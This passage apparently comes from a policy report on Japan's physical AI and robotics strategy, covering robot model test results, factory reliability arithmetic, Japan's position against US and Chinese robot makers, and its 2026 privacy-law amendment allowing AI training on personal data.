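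Simulated tests can also make robots look better than they are. The older Physical Intelligence model π0.5 is a good example because several developers have compared their own models with it. *NF-VLA* (2026) used LIBERO, a popular simulated test with 40 tasks. *WLA³* (2026) used six tasks on a real robot, with changes to object positions, lighting or background. *LM-X* (2026) used seven tasks on four real robots that were rare or absent in the new model's original training data.

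| Test | Setting | π0.5 | Developer's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 2,000 attempts | Simulation | 96.9% | *NF-VLA*, 98.4% |
| Six tasks with changed conditions | Real robot | 66.2% | *WLA³*, 81.9% |
| Seven tasks, 20 attempts each | Four real robots | 36.4% | *LM-X*, 73.5% |

The tasks differ, so the fall from 97% to 36% doesn't measure only the gap between simulation and reality. The developers also had an interest in their own models winning. But all the models in the two real-robot tests had extra training on the tasks, and π0.5 still failed often. LIBERO is now too easy to show which robot model a factory should buy.

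Robot models usually work better with new lighting or a new background than with a moved camera or a different starting position, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) cites experiments in which a model worked when each change was made separately but failed when several were made together.

### Packing a mixed order

Suppose a warehouse robot has to pack a jar of coffee, a bag of rice crackers and a plastic-wrapped T-shirt. A conventional robot could pack them if they always arrived in the same positions, but here they are lying in a bin with other stock.

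The robot first has to find the three items. The jar is partly hidden and the plastic sleeve reflects the ceiling lights, so the front camera's picture may not be enough. Moving an arm closer gives the wrist camera a better view.

It then has to decide the packing order. The jar should go in first and the crackers last, so that the jar doesn't crush them. A general vision-language model is useful because it has already learned from ordinary text and pictures that coffee jars are heavy and crackers break easily. The planning part of the system could pass on "pick up the jar" as its first instruction.

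For each grasp, the model produces a short series of movements, the arm carries out part of it, and the model uses new camera images to correct the next movements. The gripper can close firmly on the jar but must hold the crackers gently. Cameras are poor at measuring pressure, which is one reason Figure added touch sensors to the fingertips of its latest humanoid.

If a robot folding laundry picks up two T-shirts stuck together, it has to notice the extra one, put it back and continue with the other. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* reports that a robot learned to do this with towels.

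It is hard for a robot to learn to recover from mistakes if its training data contains only perfect demonstrations. If every operator in the data picks up exactly one shirt, the model hasn't learned what to do when the robot picks up two. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which can lead to an even less familiar situation. Developers can reduce this problem by including recordings in which a robot makes a mistake and a person takes over, as Ai and colleagues did.

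A warehouse can also check the result without relying on the robot model. A scale under the box would detect a second shirt, and a barcode scanner would detect the wrong coffee. If the robot still can't fix the mistake, it can stop and call a person.

### Why 99% isn't enough

Packing this order might take ten steps, such as finding, lifting and placing each item and then closing the box. If each step succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. For ten steps at 99% each, that is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

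| Success rate per step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

If a robot packed 1,000 orders a day, with ten steps per order and a 99% success rate at each step, it would get about 96 orders wrong. Fixing them at two minutes each would take a worker more than three hours, much of the labour the robot was supposed to save.

Letting the robot retry failed steps greatly reduces bad orders. If it detects 90% of its failed steps and can repeat them with the same 99% chance of success, the success rate for each step rises to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 99.9%, and the number of bad orders falls from 96 to about 11. A company that already has a fairly good robot may gain more from better recovery than from better grasping.

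In practice, failures often aren't independent. If a camera slips, every order may go wrong until someone straightens it. A warehouse might prefer this to scattered mistakes, because a technician can fix the problem once. But when failures cluster this way, good results from a single afternoon are less reassuring.

Most robot tests include too few attempts to prove much about reliability. If a robot succeeds 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 consecutive successes. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) describes a test that gave each model 120 attempts at picking up and placing objects in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. That is a reasonable number for a laboratory, but it allowed only three attempts per task. A robot that fails one time in five has about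 an even chance of succeeding all three times.

### Tests in unfamiliar places

Figure published one of the hardest tests on 17 September 2026. Its humanoid robots, running the Helix 2.5 model, had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had not been in before. Salvador (2026) reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of the trials.

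A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. If a task had ten equally difficult steps, a 56% success rate would mean about 94% per step. A version of the model without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9% of trials. This is probably the best evidence so far that recordings of people can make up for some of the shortage of robot data. However, these are the company's own results, and a family would soon stop using a robot that failed almost half the time.

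Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data. They gave it 14 series of three to six instructions and measured the share of individual instructions it followed. π0.7 did much better than the company's two previous models. This is an easier measure than Figure's, because a robot that follows 90% of instructions would complete a series of five only 59% of the time.

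In experiments, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time at new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The training data is so large that the researchers can't always tell whether a task is new or resembles one in the data.

In their most striking experiment, the researchers taught π0.7 to fold laundry on small, light robots, then had it fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. They had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. The model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators on their first attempts at folding shirts with the same arms. The model also used a different grip from the one in its training data, approaching the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better.

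If this works for other jobs, companies could collect data with cheap robots and use it on expensive industrial ones. But matching people's first attempts is a fairly low standard, since the operators would presumably have improved with practice.

The researchers also taught π0.7 new jobs by talking to it. One job, cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, was missing from its robot data and was too long and complicated for it to do unaided. It did much better when a person gave one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a planning model on those spoken instructions, and the robot did the job by itself about as well as it had with a coach. A factory could use this method to pass on some of an experienced worker's knowledge without asking the worker to operate a robot. The method would help less with a skill such as bending hull plates, because the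 worker may not be able to put the important part into words.

### Robots in factories and warehouses

Google DeepMind released its newest robot model on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In the company's tests of more than 200 tasks, the model was 20% to 30% faster than earlier models. The tasks included tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquids with a pipette.

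The model also worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of a loose pile and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese report on the release. One model kept track of the work while another moved the arms and hands.

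According to the Chinese financial newspaper 科创板日报, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably. He said it did only slightly worse on the real line than before the move. This is encouraging because a factory can spare a few weeks for preparation much more easily than a year.

The meaning of 96% depends on what the companies counted. If they counted individual brackets, a line that needs 500 brackets in an eight-hour shift would have a failure about every 24 minutes. If they counted whole containers of ten, the robot succeeded with about 99.6% of individual brackets. The companies haven't published the number of attempts, how long the trial lasted or how the robot's pace compared with the line's. They call the trial a proof of concept, so it is weaker evidence than regular paid work would be.

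Amazon's experience shows that a good demonstration may not lead to lasting use. In October 2025 the company announced Blue Jay, a warehouse system that coordinated several robotic arms. According to a February 2026 update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), Amazon no longer uses the system in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology. The update gives no reason. Amazon has continued to pursue robot models, and by December it had a 62-billion-parameter model running on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site.

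Humanoids are selling faster, but many go to undemanding jobs. HumanoidMegaHub, citing Counterpoint Research, reported that companies shipped more than 16,000 worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, and that theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. A robot that greets visitors can fail fairly often without serious consequences, so shipments are a poor guide to whether humanoids can do factory work.

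The most useful evidence would be how many items a robot handles per hour, how much of the shift it works and how often a person has to help. Buyers in Japan should ask for these figures over several months, including for robots the government has subsidised. A robot with a 99% success rate in a video could easily be working at a third of a person's speed.

### How narrow is physical AI?

The strongest robot models depend heavily on general-purpose ones. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on Gemma 3 and the system's image generator on BAGEL, both general-purpose models. Gemma 3 is also the basis of the medical model MedGemma, so a robot that folds shirts and a program that examines X-rays can be built on the same model.

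Developers commonly build robot models from general vision-language models. *Sensorimotor Alignment* draws on an experiment in which researchers did this with eight models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen series and none of them Japanese. Nvidia is also promoting a different approach, in which advanced AI agents write readable code for robots. This would make robots depend even more directly on progress in general-purpose models.

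General models are also catching up with specialised ones in robotics. Ai and colleagues compared π0.7, a general model, with earlier models that they had trained separately to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes. Without extra training for each task, π0.7 performed about as well as the specialised models, and it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour. However, its training data included the specialised models' attempts, and it did worse when the researchers left out data from robots working autonomously. Specialised models were therefore still useful, partly as a source of training data.

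Google DeepMind has the same ambition for robots in general, and in *Gemini Robotics* it advertises its models as an "intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". If that works, a robot maker could buy most of its AI from a supplier, as many companies now buy access to a language model.

A Japanese robot company can download a general-purpose model that has already learned what a coffee jar is, and spend its money on recordings of robots at work, which are much harder to get. But it then depends on a foreign supplier, as many makers of vertical AI do. The government's plan for Noetra takes the same technical approach as π0.7. The physical half of Furukawa's narrow AI strategy will need a good general-purpose model, whatever its source.

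## Can Japan compete with the United States and China in robots?

Japan can compete in industrial robots, where its companies are still among the strongest in the world, and in the precision parts inside them. It is well behind in newer robots that move around and do varied jobs. The government wants Japanese companies to have more than 30% of the world market for those newer robots by 2040, but that looks unlikely unless Japan learns to make them cheaply.

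### Sales and installations

Chinese factories installed almost ten times as many industrial robots as Japanese factories in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. The United States overtook Japan to become the second-largest market.

| Measure | Japan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 36,219 | almost 38,500 | 354,000 |
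| Change from 2024 | −19% | +12% | +20% |
| Companies' share of world industrial robot sales, 2022 | 65.9% | 0.5% | 15.1% |
| Companies' share of world service robot sales, 2022 | 11.7% | 35.5% | 33.3% |

The sales shares come from slides that the economy ministry prepared in January 2026. Service robots work outside factories, in places such as warehouses, shops and hospitals, and the ministry counted drones among them. The service market was worth 2.8 trillion yen in 2022, three and a half times as much as the industrial one. Combining the two markets gives China about 29% of all robot sales, the United States 28% and Japan 24%. Japan was a fairly close third, but most of its sales were in the smaller industrial market.

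Japanese officials often put the country's share of industrial robots at about 70%. The government's AI Robotics Strategy gives that figure for 2024 and describes a market centred on cars and semiconductors. The figure probably measures value or a narrower market. It can't be Japan's share of all the industrial robots sold that year, because Chinese makers installed about 170,000 in China alone, or 31% of the world total, which leaves less than 70% for makers from all other countries combined. *本土模型+千万机器人！日本祭出"主权AI"大计，2.3万亿美元押未来* cites a more believable estimate from the International Federation of Robotics, that Japan makes about half of the world's industrial robots.

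Japan exports most of the robots it makes. If it builds anything close to half of the world's robots and installs only 6% of the world total, it must export more than four in five of those it builds. The United States relies heavily on imports from Japan and Europe, according to Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade*. In this market, American companies buy from Japan far more than they compete with it.

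China is both the biggest customer and the main competitor. The economy ministry acknowledges that Japan's share of industrial robot sales has been falling, and Chinese brands have supplied more than half of the robots installed in China since 2024. But foreign makers' installations there rose 27% last year, compared with 15% for Chinese makers, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), and the Chinese makers' share slipped from 57% to 55%. Foreign companies installed about 159,000 robots in China, more than four times as many as all makers installed in Japan. That total includes European and Korean robots, but it is good evidence that China's factories still buy from abroad.

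One good year doesn't reverse the trend, though. Carmakers in China installed 38% more robots in 2025 than in 2024, and car plants are the customers Japanese robot makers serve best. A slowdown in those carmakers' investment could quickly undo the gain.

Humanoids are still a small part of the robot industry. Companies shipped them at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026, compared with more than 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025. Japan's weakness in humanoids has therefore done it little harm so far, but the government's 2040 sales target depends on humanoids and other multipurpose robots.

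### Price

The Chinese company Unitree sells its R1 humanoid for $5,900, or about 900,000 yen. A robot at that price can't replace a factory arm, but a university or a small software company can buy several and write programs that make the robot more useful to later customers.

American and Chinese companies also have more money. The economy ministry reports that Figure raised more than 150 billion yen in September 2025 and was valued at about 5.9 trillion yen. Japan's largest robot start-ups have raised tens of billions of yen each. Mujin, which makes robots that pick goods in warehouses, had raised 59.6 billion yen in total by the end of 2025.

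The Chinese company Unitree probably owes its advantage over Japanese robot makers more to cheap parts and a large home market than to funding. It raised about 20 to 25 billion yen in June 2025, less than the 36.4 billion that Japan's Mujin raised that December. The economy ministry notes that makers of electric and self-driving cars have driven down the price of the cameras, laser sensors and batteries that robots also use. In one case, the price of sensors fell by about half in four years. China makes more electric cars than any other country, so its robot companies are close to the factories that mass-produce these parts.

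Japanese robot makers compete on reliability. An hour's stoppage at a car plant can cost the owner more than a cheaper robot saves, and Japanese makers have decades of experience with machines that run long shifts under heavy loads. This should protect Fanuc and Yaskawa in car plants for some time. Reliability helped much less in service robots, where, as the AI Robotics Strategy acknowledges, customers cared more about low prices and easy installation. A robot that carries plates in a restaurant, for example, doesn't need to be accurate to a fraction of a millimetre.

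### Motors, reducers, sensors and chips

Parts may be a safer business for Japan than finished robots. A robot's joint needs a motor and usually a reducer, a set of gears that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. If the gears are slightly loose, the error grows along the length of the arm and the gripper misses its target. The AI Robotics Strategy lists motors, reducers and sensors among Japan's strengths. A humanoid has dozens of joints, so Japanese companies could earn a lot by selling parts for humanoids, even if they don't build the robots themselves.

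That would require Chinese and American humanoid makers to buy Japanese parts, but a company that sells a robot for $5,900 has little to spend on each joint. Cheap humanoids may use less precise gears and rely on cameras and software to correct the errors. Better AI could therefore reduce the value of precise parts in some jobs, which would be bad for Japan. This seems less likely in tasks such as inserting connectors, where a millimetre's error matters and the gripper hides the socket from the camera.

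Japan is a strong supplier of chips but not the leader. According to the government's February slides, Japan's Renesas has 15.5% of the market for microcontrollers, the small chips that control individual devices such as motors, behind Germany's Infineon with 20.2% and NXP of the Netherlands with 19.2%. In power chips, which regulate the current to a motor, Fuji Electric, Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba together have about 9%, half of Infineon's share. Japanese developers depend mainly on Nvidia for the chips that run large robot models.

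Cameras are more promising. At an April meeting of the government's working group on AI and semiconductors, one member argued that physical AI can't do without Japan's optical technology and image sensors, because robots need sharp images and depth measurements. The minutes don't identify who said what, but Sony's chairman, Kenichiro Yoshida, was one of the nine members present. The argument is reasonable even if it came from a company that sells cameras, because a robot maker can change its AI model with a software update but has to redesign the machine to change the camera.

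### Factory data and the shared robot model

Supporters of the government's strategy argue that Japan's factories have data that foreign AI companies lack. Japan uses robots intensively. IFR counted 446 industrial robots for every 10,000 factory workers in Japan, compared with 166 in China. But China's factories have about 2 million robots in total, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan's, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

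The number of robots is also a poor guide to the amount of useful data. Robot models learn most from varied tasks, but many factory arms repeat one movement for years. Many older robots have no cameras, so their logs contain joint angles but no images of the objects they handled.

Records of failures are probably more valuable. A plant may have recorded which welds later failed inspection, what the sensors measured at the time and how a technician fixed the problem. A developer could use these records to train a model to spot bad welds, or to test whether a new robot is good enough. Officials seem to recognise this, since the strategy lists high-quality test data and the safety of complete systems as areas where Japan's experience should help.

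Most of this data stays inside individual companies, in different formats. The main attempt to change that is the AI Robot Association (AIRoA), which researchers and companies founded in December 2024. It collects robot data, trains a shared model on it and lets members build their own versions. In return, members must contribute some of the data they produce. AIRoA does this work under a NEDO contract that runs from fiscal 2025 to 2029.

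AIRoA had 18 full members in July 2025, including Toyota, Nissan, Hitachi, Denso and Mitsubishi Electric. Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, three of Japan's best-known robot makers, were not among them. Their absence matters because few companies know more about how robots behave in factories. But they also have the most to lose from sharing, since a good shared model would help new competitors too. Fanuc and Yaskawa have since invested in Noetra, so they aren't opposed to all joint projects.

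The association plans to release a test version of its robot model as open-source software around June 2027. Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind already have models that work with several kinds of robot, so AIRoA's first version will almost certainly be behind them. It could still be useful to Japanese companies that don't want to send factory recordings to an American supplier.

### Software that works on different robots

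Japanese makers have traditionally built a robot's hardware and software together for one purpose. This works well for a welding line but is expensive for a hotel, a bakery and a care home that each want a few robots for different jobs. The AI Robotics Strategy admits that the industry has been slow to adopt the cheaper approach of combining standard parts and programs from several suppliers.

The economy ministry wants to fix this with an open development platform. It would separate software from hardware, so a small company could write a program for packing boxes and sell it to users of robot arms from several makers. The ministry plans to build on existing open tools and add a system for testing whether programs are reliable. It presents the platform partly as protection against suppliers from "countries of concern", which almost certainly means China above all.

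This plan could conflict with the interests of the companies it is supposed to help. A robot maker earns money from its own control system partly because customers who have learned it are reluctant to switch. Standard software would make switching easier. The ministry expects robot makers to lead the project, which should make the platform more reliable but could also make it less open.

### Labour shortages don't guarantee orders

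Installations of industrial robots in Japan fell by almost a fifth in 2025, and IFR expects only slight growth in the short to medium term. Yet Japan ought to be one of the best places in the world to sell robots, because its working-age population has been falling since 1995 and many warehouses, building sites and care homes can't find enough staff.

Part of the explanation is that the worst shortages are in jobs that industrial robots can't do. A care home needs help with lifting, cleaning and fetching, in rooms full of people and furniture. The strategy also describes a vicious circle in which robot makers won't invest in mass production because they see too few customers, and customers won't buy because robots made in small numbers are expensive.

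The government has tried to break this circle before, with robot plans in 2015 and 2019. Officials now say those plans led to useful trials and closer cooperation between universities and companies, but not to widespread use. There were too few system integrators, the companies that fit robots into a workplace, and orders were too small to keep production lines busy.

Telexistence, a Tokyo company whose robots restock drinks in convenience stores, is an example of both Japan's progress in robots and the small scale of their use. It had raised more than 27.5 billion yen by the start of 2026. In 2022, the FamilyMart chain announced that it would put the company's robots in 300 stores, a large trial by Japanese standards but only about 2% of the chain's stores in Japan.

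Japanese companies can also expand by buying foreign robot makers. In October 2025 SoftBank agreed to buy the robot business of the Swiss company ABB, one of the largest robot makers outside Japan, for about $5.4 billion, roughly fourteen times what Mujin has ever raised. The deal would give SoftBank more robots and customers, but not necessarily create more factories or jobs in Japan.

### The AI Robotics Strategy

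The ministries adopted the AI Robotics Strategy on 26 March 2026 and amended it on 27 May. It covers multipurpose robots, such as humanoids, four-legged robots and arms on wheels. The economy ministry drafted the strategy with an expert panel and leads much of the work.

| Date | Step or target |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2026 | Adoption of the strategy, with a sales target for 2040 |
| 27 May 2026 | Addition of a target for robots in use |
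| End of 2026 | Action plan for the wider growth strategy |
| About June 2027 | Test version of AIRoA's robot model |
| 2040 | Sales of 20 trillion yen and more than 30% of the world market |
| 2040 | About 10 million AI robots in use in Japan |

The sales target is based on a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that the world market for multipurpose robots will reach about 60 trillion yen by 2040, with most of the growth after 2030. Japanese companies sold about 0.85 trillion yen of industrial and service robots combined in 2022, so they would have to sell more than 20 times as much to meet the target. They would also have to nearly triple their 2022 share of the service robot market while competing with companies that are already ahead.

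The target of 10 million robots in use is even more demanding. The March summary of the strategy didn't include it. The May version set the target and expanded the 16 fields for robots listed in an April economy ministry presentation to 18, adding medical care and food. To reach the target starting in 2027, Japan would have to install about 714,000 robots a year, not counting replacements for those that wear out. That is roughly 20 times the number of industrial robots it installed in 2025.

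Whether Japan can reach its target for robot use will depend largely on the price of each robot. Ten million robots at the price of Unitree's R1 would cost about 9 trillion yen. At 5 million yen each, closer to the price of a good car, they would cost 50 trillion. The government projects only 10.5 trillion yen of public and private investment in physical AI through fiscal 2040, although that may not include what ordinary users spend on robots. So Japan could reach its target for use most easily by importing cheap Chinese robots, but that would not help it meet its sales target and would worry the officials who want to depend less on China.

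The choice of first jobs is more realistic because it fits what robots can do now. The strategy starts with eight kinds of task that many industries share, including inspection, carrying, cleaning, loading pallets, and welding or painting, and leaves delicate finger work for later. A cleaning robot's mistake, such as missing a corner, is also easier to fix than dropping a patient.

### Mass production, a research hub and government orders

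The government's policy package offers to help pay for factories that mass-produce multipurpose robots and their main parts. The government also wants to quickly set up a central hub for research and training, according to TechRadar's *Japan reveals new Noetra plan to flood the country*. The hub would have mock-ups of factories, warehouses, disaster sites and nuclear plants being dismantled, and computers for training models on data that robots collect there.

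A hub like this could be very useful to small companies. A start-up could test a new gripper in a mock warehouse without persuading a warehouse owner to stop work. The hub could also test robots from different makers on the same task under the same conditions, which would give buyers the reliability figures that companies rarely publish.

The package includes no funding figures for the factories or the hub. The biggest confirmed sum for robots is the 387.3 billion yen for Noetra's large model in fiscal 2026, and a model is only one part of a robot. GENIAC also supports robot models for up to three years, covering half of large companies' costs and two-thirds of smaller companies' costs, including robots and staff.

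Robot companies seem to want more certainty. On 12 November, they asked Prime Minister Takaichi for support from development to mass production and several years of help for customers, as 春夏冬 reported in Nihon Jiji Shimbun. She told Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for growth strategy, to reflect their requests in the action plan due by the end of the year. A firm budget for factories would be the clearest sign that the government had listened.

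Government orders could help break the vicious circle. In its strategy, the government promises steady public demand for robots in disaster response, construction, defence and research, but gives no numbers. The draft budget for fiscal 2026 suggests that defence will come first: it includes about 6.8 billion yen for research on AI-controlled combat vehicles, compared with about 200 million yen for using AI to raise productivity on construction sites.

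South Korea has been more specific. It will spend 310 billion won, or about 33 billion yen, on AI robots for public services, starting with around 1,400 next year and reaching 15,000 by 2030, according to 권 (2026), in *경제8단체 "AI로봇 공공보급 환영…피지컬 AI 강국 첫걸음*. The robots will go to the police, fire service and armed forces. South Korea also wants to be one of the world's top three countries in AI robots by 2030, according to 류 (2026), in *[대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트]새만금·대경권 양대 축으로 AI로봇 글로벌 3강으로 키운다*. Japan therefore has a serious rival for third place. South Korea has the most robots per factory worker in the world, and its companies can plan around a published number of orders.

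### Self-driving vehicles

Japan is further behind in self-driving vehicles than in robots. By the end of 2025, the American company Waymo was selling driverless rides in several cities, including San Francisco and Phoenix, and Baidu was doing the same in Chinese cities such as Wuhan. Japan's first regular driverless service began in 2023 in Eiheiji, a small town north-east of Kyoto, with slow electric carts on a fixed route of about two kilometres. In 2025, Waymo also began collecting data on the streets of Tokyo, with human drivers still in the cars.

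The AI Robotics Strategy mostly leaves self-driving cars to other plans because their market and rules differ, but officials expect self-driving cars and robots to have much in common. GENIAC has also supported a Japanese model for understanding road scenes. The rules that Nakatsuka wants to loosen probably explain part of the delay.

Japan has some of the world's largest carmakers, excellent parts suppliers and a shortage of bus and taxi drivers. These advantages didn't give it an early lead in driverless taxis, because the hardest part was the software and the driving data behind it. The government cites much the same advantages for robots, and Japan's robot makers could face the same problem if they keep improving their machines and leave the AI to others.

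## What data and legal changes does the plan need?

Specialised AI needs records to learn from and legal permission to do its job. In July 2026 parliament passed a law that will let developers train models on personal data, including medical and criminal records, without asking the people concerned. The change may not take effect until July 2028. The rules on using finished AI systems need more work, but most complaints are about missing or unclear rules, many of which ministries can fix with guidelines.

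The new law matters most in fields that deal with people, such as medicine. A steelmaker's furnace logs usually contain no personal data, so privacy law doesn't stop the company from sharing them. The obstacles there are trade secrets and incompatible formats. How much the law matters for robots depends on where they work, because a robot in a care home records residents' faces, while a camera above a bin of metal brackets records nothing that identifies anyone.

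### Training on personal data without consent

At present, a Japanese company generally needs people's consent to pass on their personal data, or to collect sensitive data such as their medical history, criminal record or beliefs. The amended Act on the Protection of Personal Information removes this requirement if the only purpose is to produce statistics or develop AI.

The secretariat of the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, explains the exemption in *政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (2026). Organisations will be able to share personal data with each other and collect sensitive data that is already public, for example by copying it from websites. Government bodies will also be able to share the personal data they hold.

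The exemption covers only models that have no link to particular people. A model trained on 100,000 scans to recognise tumours should qualify, but not a system that stores which patients had tumours so that an insurer can look them up. Language models are harder to classify because they sometimes repeat parts of their training data.

The organisation sharing the data and the one receiving it must both publish their names and what they plan to make. They must also agree in writing that the data is only for that purpose. The recipient can't use it for anything else or pass it on, and must keep it secure and delete it when no longer needed.

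### A hospital group's records

Suppose a group of ten hospitals has scans and records from 200,000 patients, and a software company wants to use them to train a model that detects early pancreatic cancer. Asking each patient for consent, at five minutes per patient, would take staff almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of one person's working time. Patients who had moved away would often be missing from the data.

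| | Present rules | Under the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Each patient's, unless another exception applies | None |
| How patients find out | The hospital asks them | The hospital and the company publish notices |
| Names and addresses | Shared if patients agree | Removed if the project doesn't need them and removal is feasible |
| Other uses of the data | Possible if patients agree | Banned |

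The rule on names is somewhat open to interpretation. The company doesn't need a patient's name to learn what a tumour looks like, so the hospital should remove the name from the scan. But the company might need names to match one person's records from two hospitals, and names in doctors' notes can be hard to remove.

Patients will be able to ask the hospital to stop sharing their data and ask the company to delete it, though probably only on certain grounds. Deleting a record doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

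The hospital could also hire the company to build a model for the hospital's own use. Contractors can generally handle personal data without separate consent, but the amended law expressly bans them from using it beyond the job they were hired for, so the company couldn't use the records to improve a product for other customers. The exemption is much more useful to a company that wants to combine several hospitals' records and sell the result, which is the kind of business the government wants vertical AI to create.

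Doctors have a separate duty of confidentiality. The upper house asked the government to explain in its medical guidelines how this duty and research ethics rules fit with the exemption. Until it does, a cautious hospital lawyer could easily advise against sharing anything.

### The "AI colony" warning and the opposition

The cabinet submitted the bill on 7 April and the upper house passed it on 10 July, according to the law firm newsletter *個人情報保護法ニュースNo21 令和8年改正法成立 衆参附帯決議* (三宅法律事務所, 2026). The biggest dispute was over sharing medical histories together with names and addresses, the firm's lawyer Masayuki Watanabe wrote in an earlier issue, *個人情報保護法ニュースNo19 令和8年改正法案 国会審議状況* (渡邉, 2026).

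Hisashi Matsumoto, Furukawa's predecessor, defended the bill on 5 June. He said AI was developing so fast that Japan had to press ahead with it, "or we'll end up becoming an 'AI colony'", according to AsiaOne's *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind* (2026).

Some opposition parties wanted to exclude sensitive data from the exemption and called the penalties too weak. Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communist Party voted against the bill. Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, objected that companies could pass on medical histories under patients' real names. The magazine FACTA reported that the opposition lawmaker Akira Nagatsuma accused Matsumoto on 27 May of doing whatever businesses told him, and that the Japan Medical Association had called the plan "extremely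 dangerous".

Matsumoto's argument explains why Japan needs more training data, but not why patients shouldn't be able to refuse. A right to opt out would have left most of the data available if few patients used that right. The "colony" argument also has a gap, because the law doesn't reserve the data for Japanese developers. It also covers foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan while offering goods or services there, according to PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026). An American company that met the conditions, including those on sending data abroad, could presumably train on Japanese hospital records. The law will reduce Japan's dependence only if hospitals choose Japanese developers or negotiate good terms with foreign ones.

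### Penalties and start dates

Companies that illegally obtain or use personal data will have to pay a penalty equal to the profit they made, but only in serious cases that affect more than 1,000 people. This is a weak deterrent. If a company makes 100 million yen from misusing data and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, it would pay 25 million yen on average and keep 75 million. A start-up that hasn't sold anything yet may have no profit to lose. Misuse of data on 800 people with a rare disease would fall below the threshold, however sensitive the data.

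Other parts of the law are stronger. Katsuya Uga, a leading scholar of information law, said in BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026) that the old conditions for ordering a company to stop were so strict that the regulator had issued only one emergency order in 20 years. The amendment relaxes those conditions and adds criminal penalties for obtaining data dishonestly. Uga welcomed both changes but regretted that the government had left out lawsuits by consumer groups on behalf of many victims.

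Some provisions of the amended personal information protection law, including those on penalties, take effect on 17 January 2027, according to *個人情報保護法ニュースNo22 令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布* (渡邉, 2026). The rest should take effect within two years of the law's promulgation on 17 July 2026. The regulator still has to decide which kinds of AI development qualify and exactly what companies must publish.

Parliament's lower house warned against defining the exemption too narrowly. The upper house put more weight on protecting people, and asked the government to consider the risk that models might identify individuals or guess sensitive facts about them. If the exemption starts in July 2028, developers will have only about two years to use it before the government's 2030 goals for vertical AI fall due.

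A companion law will let certified companies use government data, including maps, to develop products such as self-driving systems. Road maps raise fewer privacy concerns than medical records, so sharing them seems a fairly easy way to help physical AI.

### Furukawa's reform principles

The government's wider legal agenda began on 1 October 2026, when Prime Minister Takaichi told Furukawa and two other ministers to produce, by the end of the year, a description of Japan transformed by AI, principles for reform and an action plan. 日本時事新聞 reported that officials' first sketch, set in 2030, includes public offices that offer people support before they apply, AI that writes nursing records, and factories that share skilled workers' knowledge.

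Furukawa's agenda paper for the council's first meeting, on 22 October, cites an estimate that AI agents in 2026 can complete tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. The length of these tasks has doubled roughly every seven months, according to 春夏冬. If that continued, agents could do tasks of about 350 hours, or two months of full-time work, by 2030. Rules based on what AI can do now would quickly become outdated. The paper therefore proposes using trials to learn about risks and keep updating the rules. It would in principle allow trials that collect data for AI development, as long as they were safe.

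By late November the draft had five principles: redesigning work around AI, keeping people in charge, improving rules quickly, serving all users and maintaining strategic autonomy. Its most practical part is a default rule that organisations should normally use a technology once tests show it is at least as accurate and safe as a person. People should know when AI is involved and be able to ask for human help, as 春夏冬 reported.

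One city used satellite images and AI to check which crops farmers had planted, cutting the staff it needed from about 300 to 40 and their working time from about 2,100 hours to 320. A rule requiring an inspector to visit every field would have prevented most of that saving.

The newest version of the plan is in an interim report that the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council compiled on 7 December. It states that humans should make final decisions and bear final responsibility, according to *Japan Govt to Draw Up AI, Digital Reform Principles*. The government will also examine whether AI could do the in-person or visual checks required by more than 16,000 regulations and ordinances.

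Human control and the default rule can conflict. In local health screening, at least two doctors must read each image, and the health ministry is considering allowing just one. This would halve the number of readings by doctors, but if a doctor has to make every final decision, the number can't fall much further, however good the AI becomes. Requiring a person to make every final decision is sensible for cancer screening but would be wasteful for counting rice fields.

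### Unclear rules

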